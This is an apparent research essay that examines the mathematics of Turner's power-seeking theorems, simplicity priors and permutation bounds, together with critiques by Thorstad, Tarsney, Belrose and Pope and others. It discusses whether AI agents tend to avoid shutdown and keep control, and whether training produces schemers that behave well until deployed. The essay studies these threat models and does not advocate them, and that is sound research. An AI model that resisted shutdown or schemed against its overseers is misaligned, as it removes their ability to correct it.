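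Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in the published paper. They write that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work. Randomness causes this difficulty when the probabilities don't match. If shutting down led to a fair coin flip between two kinds of candy, and waiting led to a choice between two fair coin flips over other outcomes, a permutation could still match the first flip with one of the others because all three flips are fair.

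Without a match, orbit majority can fail. Suppose that shutting down leads to candy for certain, while waiting leads to a choice between two fair coin flips. One flip ends in chocolate or a hug, and the other in cake or a song. Of the 120 ways to assign the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 to the five end states, shutting down has the higher average reward in 64 and waiting in 56. A coin flip that may land on a much worse outcome has a lower average reward than a certain outcome of middling value, and this outweighs the advantage of having two flips to choose from. The proportions stay the same if the states Start and Wait! and the rewards −100,000 and −1,000,000 are included in the permutations, so the option-closing action does better in most of a full orbit.

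In other orbits of the same environment, most reward functions favour waiting. If one of the five end states has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, waiting is better in four cases and shutting down in one. So without the symmetry condition, we need to know the particular rewards to tell which option an orbit mostly favours, and the theorem was supposed to make that unnecessary. The condition's failure doesn't imply that most reward functions favour shutdown.

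### How far near-symmetry helps

Turner told AXRP that the exact match required by Proposition 6.9 is a "pretty delicate graphical requirement", and that the version for average reward is much easier to apply. He also suspected that the results have some continuity, so changing a transition probability in one of the end states by 0.0001 should only slightly weaken the conclusion.

The proof of orbit majority supports him when the match is close. Suppose that rewards and rescaled values both lie between 0 and 1. Let φ map each option after the option-closing action close to some option after the other action, so that the mapped option and its match differ in value by at most δ under any such reward function. Each of the two proof steps that used an exact match now loses at most δ. The permutation therefore still turns R into a PS reward function whenever R prefers the option-closing action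 by more than 2δ, and exceptions are possible only when the preference is weaker.

A small change in the environment can produce a large δ. Suppose that an end state which used to be permanent now has a 0.0001 chance at each step of ejecting the agent for good. With γ = 0.99, an agent that enters this state still spends about 99% of its discounted time there. With γ = 0.999999, it spends only about 1%, and under average reward the share is zero. The more equally the agent weighs all future steps, the smaller a disturbance must be to be negligible. The average-reward theorem is the easier of the two to apply, but it is also more sensitive to such changes.

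Random ghosts are more than a small disturbance, because they spread the probability over many final states instead of making one certain, and no choice of φ makes a certain outcome nearly equal to an even spread. The sign-flip argument still works with random ghosts because it doesn't need a permutation. If going left means certain death, the probability of PS is at least 2^−c′ times that of NPS, however the ghosts move.

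## The case that permuted goals say little about the goals an agent will have

Turner and Ofer argued over how much probability a permutation carries from NPS to PS. The philosopher David Thorstad objects at an earlier step. He argues that an agent acts on the goal it has, so the permuted versions of that goal matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point with an eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues' paper. From the start state, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can stay in either inner state on the right, but in only one on the left. Thorstad's agent values shutdown at 3, the inner states on the left at 2 each, those on the right at 1 each, and the start and the two entrances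 at 0. He writes this as (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), with shutdown first.

This agent, whose values are (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), which favours the right-hand room, and swapping it with one of the 2s gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), which favours the left. The eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements, and under average reward shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19%. Thorstad calls facts about these rearrangements "motivationally inert", because the agent maximises its own values and not a rearrangement of them.

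He thinks the underlying worry is that a slightly different design or training environment might have given the agent one of the other arrangements, most of which favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues' model can't show this because it doesn't describe how an agent gets its values.

Thorstad doubts that, in general, an agent could easily have ended up with a permuted version of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He argues that different parents, genes and schooling would not easily have swapped these values. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now best in only six of the 24 permutations, but adding these crimes to the list has hardly made him more likely to become a criminal.

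He likewise expects that a superintelligent system, even with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The example of the old lady shows that counting arrangements is a poor way to predict a well-brought-up person's values. It doesn't establish his claim about superintelligence, because whether training resembles a good upbringing is a separate, empirical question.

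### Description length as a measure of nearness

Thorstad wants an account of which goals an agent could easily have had, and a simplicity prior is one. If the permutation φ is simple, a goal R and its permuted version φ·R have similar probabilities under this prior, so a machine that picks goals by description length could easily have picked either.

The old lady example is awkward for this account. Describing a swap of two values takes only a few bits, so a simplicity prior makes the robber's values about as probable as the helper's. Taken alone, the prior leads to the conclusion that Thorstad finds implausible.

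A defender of the prior can reply that it describes expectations before any evidence, and that an upbringing supplies evidence. Let D be the record of what a learner did in training. Bayes' rule gives

P(φ·R | D) / P(R | D) = [P(φ·R) / P(R)] · [P(D | φ·R) / P(D | R)].

The permutation inequality keeps the ratio of the priors between 2^−k and 2^k, but it doesn't limit the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose k is 3, training contains 20 independent occasions on which the two sets of values recommend different acts, and a learner follows its values nine times out of ten. If the learner helped on all 20 occasions, the likelihood ratio favours the helper's values by 9^20, which is more than 10^19, and the prior can offset a factor of at most 8.

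If training never offers a real choice between accepting shutdown and escaping it, the two likelihoods may be equal, and then the prior alone determines which goal is more probable. The argument therefore depends heavily on which permuted goals are compatible with training.

The simplicity prior partly supports Thorstad's point about the longer list of crimes. With n crimes on the list, helping is best in 1/(n+1) of the arrangements, which falls towards zero as n grows. But a program that takes the list as input needs only a few bits to assign reward 1 to helping and 0 to everything else, however long the list is. The probability of that reward function therefore stays above a fixed positive bound as more crimes are added.

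### Dreamland

Thorstad also disputes the link between the number of states and the probability of reaching them. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which every state leads to every other in one step and no state leads out. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Once Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of what either room offers, the theorem favours entering Dreamland over the rooms at every discount rate.

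Counting the arrangements shows the reversal. In the candy environment, shutting down is best in a third of them. Now suppose a Dreamland of 98 states replaces candy, and the agent can stay in any of those states. If the 100 end states all have different rewards, entering Dreamland is best in 98% of the arrangements under average reward.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, teaching agents about Dreamland would easily remedy the danger they describe. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see how alike the dream states are and value them alike, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer.

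A simplicity prior can explain why similar states should count for less. Suppose that each reward function puts 1 on a single end state and 0 on the rest, and that the machine specifies this end state in two steps. The first step specifies chocolate, hug or Dreamland, using the same number of bits for each. For Dreamland, the second step adds the number of a state, which takes about 6.6 more bits. Each of the 98 dream states then has 1/98 of chocolate's weight, so together they weigh the same as chocolate and Dreamland's share is back to a third.

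A machine that numbers all 100 end states in one list again gives Dreamland its 98%. But a universal machine can use either method, and given the environment, it can always describe chocolate as one of the two end states outside Dreamland. So the weight of the goals that favour waiting can't shrink to nothing as Dreamland grows, even though their share of an orbit does.

What distinguishes the dream states also matters. If no short description tells them apart, simple reward functions give them all the same reward, as if Dreamland were one state. But if each state is a running total of sheep, a very short program can give more reward to higher totals, and an agent with that goal goes to Dreamland. Similarly, the thousands of final positions that an agent keeps open by staying alive in Pac-Man add little weight to survival if simple goals don't distinguish between them.

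### Where power is worth having whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergent power-seeking than Thorstad is, but he too finds symmetry less useful for prediction than one might hope. He studies agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees, where each option leads to a set of lotteries over final outcomes. His "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that stays the same when outcomes are permuted, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes.

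If the lotteries available after one option include a permuted copy of those available after another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first option. This is close to the orbit theorem. But Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can both cover every pair and predict what random agents prefer.

His proof gives an agent two ways to influence which of ten outcomes occurs. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine, or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please has utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, because its expected utility is then 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please has utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others. It prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome,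 because its expected utility is then 1/4 rather than 1/9. Both descriptions treat all ten outcomes symmetrically, so we can't predict the choice from symmetry alone. We would also need to know which kind of agent is more common.

A simplicity prior violates Tarsney's symmetry condition, but it doesn't settle his example. Subtracting every utility from 1 turns an easily pleased agent into one that is hard to please, and adds only a few bits to the description of its utility function. The prior therefore gives both kinds of agent similar weight, and small differences between the machines used to define the prior can determine which kind gets more.

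Absolute power is an exception. Tarsney defines it as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no utility function ranks anything above it. He also proves more generally that if an option extends an agent's set of lotteries "in every direction", so that the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger, then every utility function that isn't indifferent between all outcomes ranks the larger set higher. Because this holds for every such function, no weighting of goals can overturn it. Thorstad's complaint about permuted values doesn't apply either, since the argument uses the agent's own values.

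The exception covers few cases in practice, because most real choices close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney expects his result to predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything near absolute power. It would predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless seeking that power had serious drawbacks or the agent's prospects were already excellent.

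Tarsney also concedes that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case even the strict result doesn't guarantee its choice. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

### Turner's later objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the theorems' "designer neutrality". They assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, so they describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement in choosing its rewards. Choosing rewards well may be difficult, but Thorstad thinks that claim needs its own argument.

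Turner had already conceded part of this argument. His 2021 post illustrates an orbit as a wheel of fortune, with a blindfolded robot in front of twelve reward functions, but he adds that rewards don't come about this way and that "we probably are far more likely to specify certain orbit elements than others". He had made a similar concession in his paper's footnote about the counting measure. Someone who accepts this can still use a simplicity prior to model which rewards designers specify.

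A later objection by Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, also applies to that model. He argues that in modern reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A network trained this way need not have the goal of getting reward, or of achieving whatever the reward function describes. So even if we could perfectly predict which reward functions designers will write, we would not thereby know what goals their systems will have.

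Turner gave this reason in his 2023 warning on the candy post, but the 2024 essay is harsher. In it, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", cites his two power-seeking papers as proof, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on such theorems.

Turner sometimes judges the two papers differently. In an undated note on his website, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, but says that the paper on retargetable decision-makers has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. On his view, a prior is relevant to trained systems only if it covers what networks learn as well as what designers write down.

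### Counting functions, programs and parameters

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a similar argument about trained networks. It concerns scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. As Joe Carlsmith set it out, a wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so training should produce a schemer, other things equal.

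Belrose and Pope give an argument of the same form that wrongly concludes training should produce a network that only memorises its training examples. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do anything on other inputs, so there are more functions of the memorising kind.

They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network saw 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999^99,999,008. The share of these that get more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet networks still learn to add.

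According to Turner, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions isn't valid. Hubinger said that in his own counting arguments he had always counted either a network's parameter settings or bit strings read as programs. The difference matters because simple functions have more programs that compute them. A fraction 2^−L of all longer bit strings start with a given L-bit program, and this fraction is the program's weight under a simplicity prior.

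In the addition example, this changes the prediction. Suppose a program for addition takes 200 bits. A program that stores the 992 answers as a plain list needs about 14,200 bits for the list alone. All the functions that depend on such a list, however many there are, together account for at most about 2^−14,200 of the strings, so addition's share is larger by a factor of roughly 2^14,000. Hubinger's reply thus defeats the comparison with memorising by replacing the equal count with a simplicity prior.

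It is less clear whether the reply also saves the argument about goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that it does, because a program that doesn't specify a goal is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and the random bits that follow it will then specify some arbitrary goal. Although each such goal is improbable, their total probability may not be small, just as the 98 dream states together had the same weight as chocolate. Another commenter asked what the counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights.

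Turner accepts neither version of Hubinger's argument. An argument about parameters would require estimating how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, and he notes that Hubinger doesn't think anyone understands that space well enough. He considers the argument about programs even weaker, because programs have less to do with neural networks than functions do.

The choice of what to count can matter even when every choice looks natural. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. That probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. In the discussion that followed, a reader proposed drawing an agent's goal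 from all the bit strings that encode a value function, weighted by length. The essay's author replied that no single encoding is privileged, which is the familiar dependence of such a prior on the reference machine.

The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. The author suggests that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution produces legs anyway because it doesn't pick sequences at random.

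### What trained networks favour

There is evidence that training is more likely to find some functions than others that fit the data equally well. Belrose and Pope report an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them were close, in parameter space, to the networks that ordinary training finds, one of which scored 98.5% on new data. The bad solutions are therefore available to ordinary training, but it does not find them. Wider networks also usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can express more functions.

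One explanation is that simple functions occupy more of the parameter space. Turner mentions some evidence that the volume of parameter settings that compute a function approximates well the probability that training finds it. If so, Hubinger was right to prefer counting parameter settings to counting functions, though nobody has done this count for scheming or for keeping options open.

It's less certain that "simple" here means having a short description. Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes. A function that reports whether a string contains an odd number of ones has a very short program, but its output changes whenever a single bit does. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they use and how training is supposed to select for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of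 the code needed to write down the algorithm. Belrose and Pope add that if one instead chooses the language so that likely outcomes get short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely".

A bias towards simple functions also differs from a bias towards simple goals. The goal of winning at chess takes one line to state once the rules are given, but a network has to compute the moves, and a function that always finds the best one may be very hard to fit into a network. Simple behaviour doesn't reveal a unique goal either, since the Occam's razor result shows that opposite reward functions of comparable complexity are compatible with the same behaviour.

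A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When they moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it, although a vast number of stranger behaviours would also have fitted the mixed episodes. This favours simplicity over counting every possible behaviour equally as a guide to what networks learn, but it doesn't show whether the simple goals are the ones that keep options open.

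Belrose and Pope doubt that even a simple, explicitly represented goal would determine how a system behaves. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If the planner had more plans to choose from, they expect it would pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

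## How many bits a suitable permutation costs

Turner and Ofer both estimated K(φ), the main term in the exponent of the transfer bound, from a program that searches for φ. Other descriptions of φ also give upper bounds on K(φ), and in some environments these bounds are much lower.

### Naming the swaps or searching for them

A program can describe an involution by listing the pairs of states it swaps. In an environment with n states, naming a state takes about log₂ n bits, so a list of j pairs takes about 2j · log₂ n bits. The program doesn't need extra bits to specify n, because it starts from a reward function it has already produced, which is a table with n entries.

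Such a list wastes some bits, since neither the order of the pairs nor the order within a pair matters. There are n!/((n−2j)! · j! · 2^j) involutions with exactly j swaps. A short program can number them in a fixed order, so the logarithm of this count, plus a few bits for j, is enough to specify one. The eight-state environment with two rooms that Thorstad discusses has 28 involutions with one swap and 420 with three. Given j, specifying one takes 4.8 bits for one swap and 8.7 for three, compared with 6 and 18 for a plain list.

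The search program instead contains a description of the environment M, the state where the agent chooses, and the two actions. With m actions, its length is about K(M) + log₂ n + 2 · log₂ m + c_s, where c_s is the length of the search code. K(φ) is at most the length of the shorter of the two descriptions, up to additive constants that depend on the reference machine.

Naming φ directly takes fewer bits than searching for it when φ has to move only a few states. The candy environment has ten possible single swaps, so naming one takes 3.3 bits, while the transition table alone takes about 23. Searching takes fewer bits when φ has to move a vast number of states and the environment has short rules. For example, a board of 200 squares, each black or white, has 2^200 positions, which is too many to list any sizeable part of them, but the rules of a game on that board might fit into 5,000 bits.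 The guaranteed share would still be only about 10^−1505.

The search also counts as short because the measure ignores running time. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. An exhaustive search through the involutions of 20 states may need about 2^34 tests, which adds about 34 bits, as many as it takes to specify any one of those involutions directly.

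### When the agent already has a model of the environment

A prior can also take the environment M as known and give R a weight of about 2^−K(R | M). The search program then receives M as input, so describing M adds nothing to the program's length. If the decision in question is marked in M, K(φ | M) is at most c_s plus a constant, however large the environment is. Turner's original proof in effect assumed this prior.

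This prior suits an agent whose goal refers to a world model the agent already has. Suppose a system has learned to predict what each action leads to, and its goal is extra code that can use those predictions. "Reach the state that no action leaves" is then a short goal, whatever label that state has. Without the model, the code would have to name the state. Similarly, a programmer who writes a reward function for an existing game simulator can use anything the simulator already computes.

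Charging for the model as well makes no difference to the comparison. Take any program that outputs both M and R. With the search code added, it outputs M and φ·R, so

K(M, φ·R) ≤ K(M, R) + c_s + c.

Every goal in the comparison comes with the same M, so M adds no more bits to the goals that favour keeping options open than to the others. Ofer's objection therefore applies to a prior over bare tables of rewards, but not to a prior over whole agents that contain an accurate model of their environment.

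A constant exponent may still be large. Code that computes visit distributions, compares sets of them and runs through involutions could easily take 500 bits on an ordinary machine, and at 500 bits the guaranteed share is about 3 × 10^−151. Describing a single swap directly takes fewer than 500 bits until the environment has about 2^250 states, whereas describing an arbitrary involution directly takes more than 500 bits once there are roughly 160 states.

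There is also a simpler way to get a constant, which needs no permutation. Suppose the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Given M, a program of fixed length can assign reward 1 to every state on the option-preserving side and 0 to the rest, and this reward function is in PS. The weights of all reward functions sum to at most 1, so the probability of PS is at least a fixed positive number. Exchanging the two sides gives a similar lower bound for NPS. So under a prior conditioned on the environment, neither probability shrinks to zero as environments grow, but these bounds alone give no reason to expect one to be larger.

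### One shutdown state and long-run average reward

For priors that don't come with the environment, the number of bits needed to specify φ depends on how much φ has to match. It has the least to match when the agent cares about average reward and shutting down leads to one permanent state, because the agent then has a single long-run outcome after the option-closing action. An involution is suitable if it sends the shutdown state to an end state that the agent can reach by the other action. The proof doesn't depend on what the involution does to the remaining states.

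Turner and colleagues use an involution of this kind in their eight-state environment. They swap an inner state of the right-hand room with the shutdown state, leaving the other six states in place, to show that the inner state tends to have more POWER than the shutdown state when γ = 1.

Naming both states takes about 2 · log₂ n bits. Ignoring the machine's constant, the guaranteed share of PS is 1/(1 + n²), which is 1/401 for 20 states and about one in a million for 1,000.

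φ only has to swap the shutdown state with the chosen end state, so the rest of it can be chosen to make the program shorter. Suppose the states are numbered from 0 to n − 1 and φ sends each state s to v − s, adding n if the result is negative. This is an involution for every v from 0 to n − 1. If v is the sum of the labels of the shutdown state and the chosen end state, minus n if the sum is at least n, φ swaps the two. The program has to specify only v, which takes log₂ n bits and raises the guaranteed share to 1/(1 + n). In the candy environment, suppose Start, Wait!, candy, chocolate and hug are labelled 0 to 4 in that order. The labels of candy and chocolate add up to 5, so v is 0. φ then swaps candy with chocolate and Wait! with hug, and it turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours waiting.

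If the states happen to be labeled suitably, specifying φ takes fewer than log₂ n bits. For example, φ can flip the last bit of each state's binary label. This swaps candy (010) with chocolate (011) and Start with Wait!, and leaves hug (100) in place because no state has the label 101. The instruction to flip the last bit has the same length however many states there are. But if candy were labeled 000 and Start 001, the flip would send candy to Start, where the agent can't stay, and the proof would fail.

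### Discounted reward

At a discount rate below 1, the order and timing of the agent's visits to states matter, as well as where it ends up. φ has to map every visit distribution available after the option-closing action to a visit distribution available after the other action. If the agent can pass through 50 states after the option-closing action, φ has to include a counterpart for each of them.

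When such a φ exists, the environment's layout often gives it a short description. In the eight-state environment, the involution for discounted reward swaps the two entrances and both pairs of inner states. Naming it as one of the 420 triple swaps takes 8.7 bits. If the labels record the side and the position within the room, φ can be described as exchanging left and right, which takes the same number of bits for rooms of any size. The reflection only has to map everything the agent can do on the left to something it can do on the right, and it does. The reverse fails because on the right the agent can also settle in a second inner state.

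Turner and colleagues expect many reinforcement learning environments to be regular in this way. In their example, a robot can move through three similar rooms, and a room number and a position within the room specify its location. They use the example for average reward, but with suitable doors it also works for discounted reward. Suppose a hub has one-way doors to rooms 1 and 2, and each room has 100 cells with the same layout. Room 1 has no exit. Room 2 allows every move that room 1 allows and also has a one-way door to room 3. Swapping rooms 1 and 2 cell by cell maps everything the robot can do in room 1 onto something it can do in room 2.

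How many bits this swap takes depends on the labels:

- If each label consists of a room number and a position, the program only has to say which two of the three rooms to exchange. There are three possibilities, so this takes 1.6 bits, and the guaranteed share is 1/4 before the machine's constant.
- If the labels are plain numbers but each room occupies a consecutive block, the program can give the first label of each block and the length of the blocks. With 301 states this takes about 25 bits, for a share of about one in 27 million.
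- If the numbering shows no pattern, the program has to pick out one involution with 100 swaps. This takes about 890 bits, for a share of about 10^−269.

In all three cases the robot has the same rooms and choices. The labels affect the unconditional prior because a reward function is a table indexed by label. The swap also requires the entrances to be equally far from the hub. If room 2 were one step farther away, matching visits would have different weights and the swap would fail, as it did in the original candy environment.

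### Scrambled labels

An arbitrary permutation of 20 states takes about 61 bits to specify, and one of 1,000 states takes about 8,500. The theorems require an involution, which takes fewer bits because there are far fewer involutions than permutations. Twenty states have about 24 billion involutions, so specifying one takes about 34 bits. For 1,000 states, it takes about 4,300.

The following table gives the guaranteed share, 1/(1 + 2^k), for each of these bit counts, where k omits the machine's constant. Including a constant of 10 bits would make the shares well below one half about a thousand times smaller.

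| Description of φ | Bits, 20 states | Guaranteed PS share | Bits, 1,000 states | Guaranteed PS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the last bit of every label | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Send s to v − s | 4.3 | 1/21 | 10 | 1/1,001 |
| Name two states to swap | 8.6 | 1/401 | 20 | about 10^−6 |
| Name an arbitrary involution | 34 | about 4 × 10^−11 | 4,306 | about 10^−1296 |
| Name an arbitrary permutation | 61 | about 4 × 10^−19 | 8,529 | about 10^−2568 |

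Scrambling the state labels adds few bits when there is one shutdown state and the agent cares about average reward, because a program can still name two states, or the number v, under any numbering. It adds many more when φ has to match many states at once. Searching for φ doesn't avoid this, because the program then has to describe the environment, and that description is also long when the labels are scrambled. The conditional prior makes the greatest difference in this case, since it replaces thousands of bits with the fixed length of the search code.

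A permutation that takes thousands of bits to describe gives a weaker guarantee than using no permutation. The reward function that gives 1 to a single end state on the option-preserving side and 0 to every other state belongs to PS, and for a known n it takes about log₂ n bits to describe. PS therefore has a probability of at least about 1/n, again before the machine's constant. With 1,000 states that is about one in a thousand, compared with 10^−1296 for an arbitrary involution. Even a swap of two states gives a weaker guarantee than this reward function, because it requires naming two states instead of one. The same lower bound holds for NPS, because the single rewarded state can be the shutdown state instead.

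So φ improves the guarantee only when it takes fewer than about log₂ n bits to describe, as a last-bit flip or an exchange of labelled rooms does. A φ with a longer description still gives every NPS reward function a PS partner, which the single goal doesn't. If someone is sure that nobody would build an agent that cares about exactly one state, the floor of 1/n disappears, but the pairing still holds for more complicated goals, provided their partners remain possible too.

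### Reversing the sign of every reward

When shutting down leaves exactly one outcome, the sign flip from R to −R does the work of φ at a fixed cost, and an elementary derivation proves it. Let f be the agent's only visit distribution after the option-closing action, let B be the set of its visit distributions after the other action, and write f · R for the value of f under R. If R makes the option-closing action strictly best, then f · R > g · R for every g in B. Reversing the sign gives

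f · (−R) = −(f · R) < −(g · R) = g · (−R) for every g in B.

So −R makes the option-closing action strictly worst, at every discount rate and for average reward. If the instruction to reverse signs takes 10 bits on a given machine, PS has at least 1/1,025 of the probability on strict preferences, whether the environment has 20 states or 2^200.

"One outcome" here means that the agent has no choices left, though chance may still affect what happens. If shutting down leads at random to one of a thousand final screens, f is the distribution over those screens, and the proof is unchanged.

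The result also holds in environments where most arrangements of the rewards favour shutdown. One example was the choice between guaranteed candy and two coin flips, where shutting down was better in 64 of 120 arrangements. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a related tendency for instrumental rationality to favour choices that leave less up to chance, even with randomly selected desires. Sign reversal gives PS the same minimum share in environments where most arrangements favour shutdown as in any other, so this minimum doesn't indicate which action most reward functions favour.

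Sign reversal also doesn't keep a reward function within its orbit. If R gives 1 to candy and 0 to the other four states, then 1 − R gives 0 to candy and 1 to the other four. No shuffling of R's rewards among the states produces 1 − R. The argument therefore compares probabilities under a simplicity prior and can't replace the proof of orbit majority.

In the candy table, where the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, subtracting each from 4 reverses their order. The shutdown rows 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 become 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, where candy has the lowest reward. The rows where candy has the middle reward, 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3, turn into each other, and the agent waits under both.

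In every environment where shutting down leaves one outcome, goals split in the same way, ranking shutdown above all the alternatives, below all of them, or in between. Reversal exchanges the first two groups, so their probabilities are within a factor of 2^c′ of each other, where c′ is the number of bits reversal takes. The goals in between all belong to PS. If reversal took no bits, PS would have at least half of the probability on strict preferences, and its lead over NPS would equal the probability of the goals in between. More options increase that lead only if simple goals distinguish between the options and rank some above shutdown and others below it.

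Reversal can fail once the option-closing action leaves two outcomes. If those outcomes have rewards of 3 and 0 and the outcomes on the other side have rewards of 1 and 2, an agent that maximises average reward takes the option-closing action under both R, to get 3, and −R, to get 0. Swapping each of the two outcomes with one on the other side would make the agent keep its options open, but this requires specifying two swaps.

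Reversal turns an NPS reward function into a PS one exactly when the worst outcome lies on the option-preserving side. It fails when the option-closing side has both the best outcome and one at least as bad as any on the other side. If all rewards are different and there are u option-closing outcomes and w option-preserving ones, reversal fails for a fraction (u − 1)/(u + w − 1) of the NPS arrangements. This fraction is 1/3 when u = w = 2, and 1/99 when u = 2 and w = 98.

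A simplicity prior can give the failures far more weight than their number suggests. A program can assign 1 to one outcome on the option-closing side, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. It has to specify only two states, however many outcomes lie on the other side. The agent chooses the option-closing side under this reward function, and still does when the signs are reversed.

### Cheap transformations in work on human preferences

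Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann use sign reversal differently in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They negate a person's reward function R and also have the planner p negate its input, so the new pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

In the power-seeking theorems the planner is fixed, because the agent always acts optimally. Reversing R alone therefore changes what the agent does, which is why it can turn an NPS reward function into a PS one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the agent's behaviour as the evidence, so it has to stay the same.

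Reversal is one of six basic operations in their paper. Another runs a planner on a reward function to obtain the behaviour, and a third turns behaviour into a reward function that assigns 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to any other. Combining these with a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, gives a planner-reward pair that treats everything the person does as perfectly rational. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to compute it, and this degenerate pair contains hardly anything more, so it is among the simplest that fit.

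Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of four combinations of these operations raises the complexity of any pair by more than c bits. One of the four is reversal, and doing it twice gives back the original pair, so it can't lower complexity by more than c bits either. This is the argument that bounds φ in both directions. They don't give a value for c, and they count a language as reasonable when its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough". The number of bits that sign reversal adds in the power-seeking case is also open, though an instruction to put a minus sign in front of each number is very short.

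All of Armstrong and Mindermann's operations take their input from the pair (p, R) itself. A program that reverses R or runs p on it already includes the bits needed to specify both. A search for φ also needs the environment, which a table of rewards doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann do start from a given environment, which they assume the observer knows perfectly, but reversing a sign would take the same number of bits without it. Counting running time wouldn't change this much either, since reversal needs only one pass through the table.

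## Whether many permutations add up to a large probability

A single permutation may give only a weak guarantee, but an environment often has an enormous number of suitable permutations, and each can turn an NPS reward function into a different PS one. When Turner corrected his theorem, he left open whether having so many permutations could make up for the bits needed to describe each one. Ofer had given Shah a reason to doubt that it could.

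### 651 bits for each of 10^196 permutations

Turner's most lopsided majority comes from an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel, it keeps control for another 49 steps with 10,000 choices at each, so it can produce 10,000^49 = 10^196 different sequences of images. The goal here is a utility function over complete sequences of images, not a reward function over states. PS now contains the utility functions that favour keeping control, and NPS those that favour dying.

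An involution can swap the one sequence that follows death with any one of the 10^196 others, leaving the rest in place. Each choice gives a separate copy, so by the n/(n+1) result, keeping control is at least as good as dying under all but about one in 10^196 versions of any utility function. Turner added that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour dying. In reply to a reader, Shah agreed that this comparison makes sense only if all utility functions are equally likely.

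Under a simplicity prior, the partners of a utility function in NPS are together guaranteed only as much weight as that one function, up to a constant factor. If the function has a program of L bits, a program for one of its partners can consist of that program, a swap instruction of constant length c, and the name of the sequence to swap with. The name takes about 651 bits, since log₂ 10^196 is about 651. Each partner therefore has a guaranteed weight of 2^−(L+651+c), and the roughly 2^651 partners together have a guaranteed weight of 2^−(L+c), compared with 2^−L for the original function.

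Ofer objects that although having N partners multiplies the total by N, picking one of N permutations takes about log₂ N bits, which divides each partner's weight by N.

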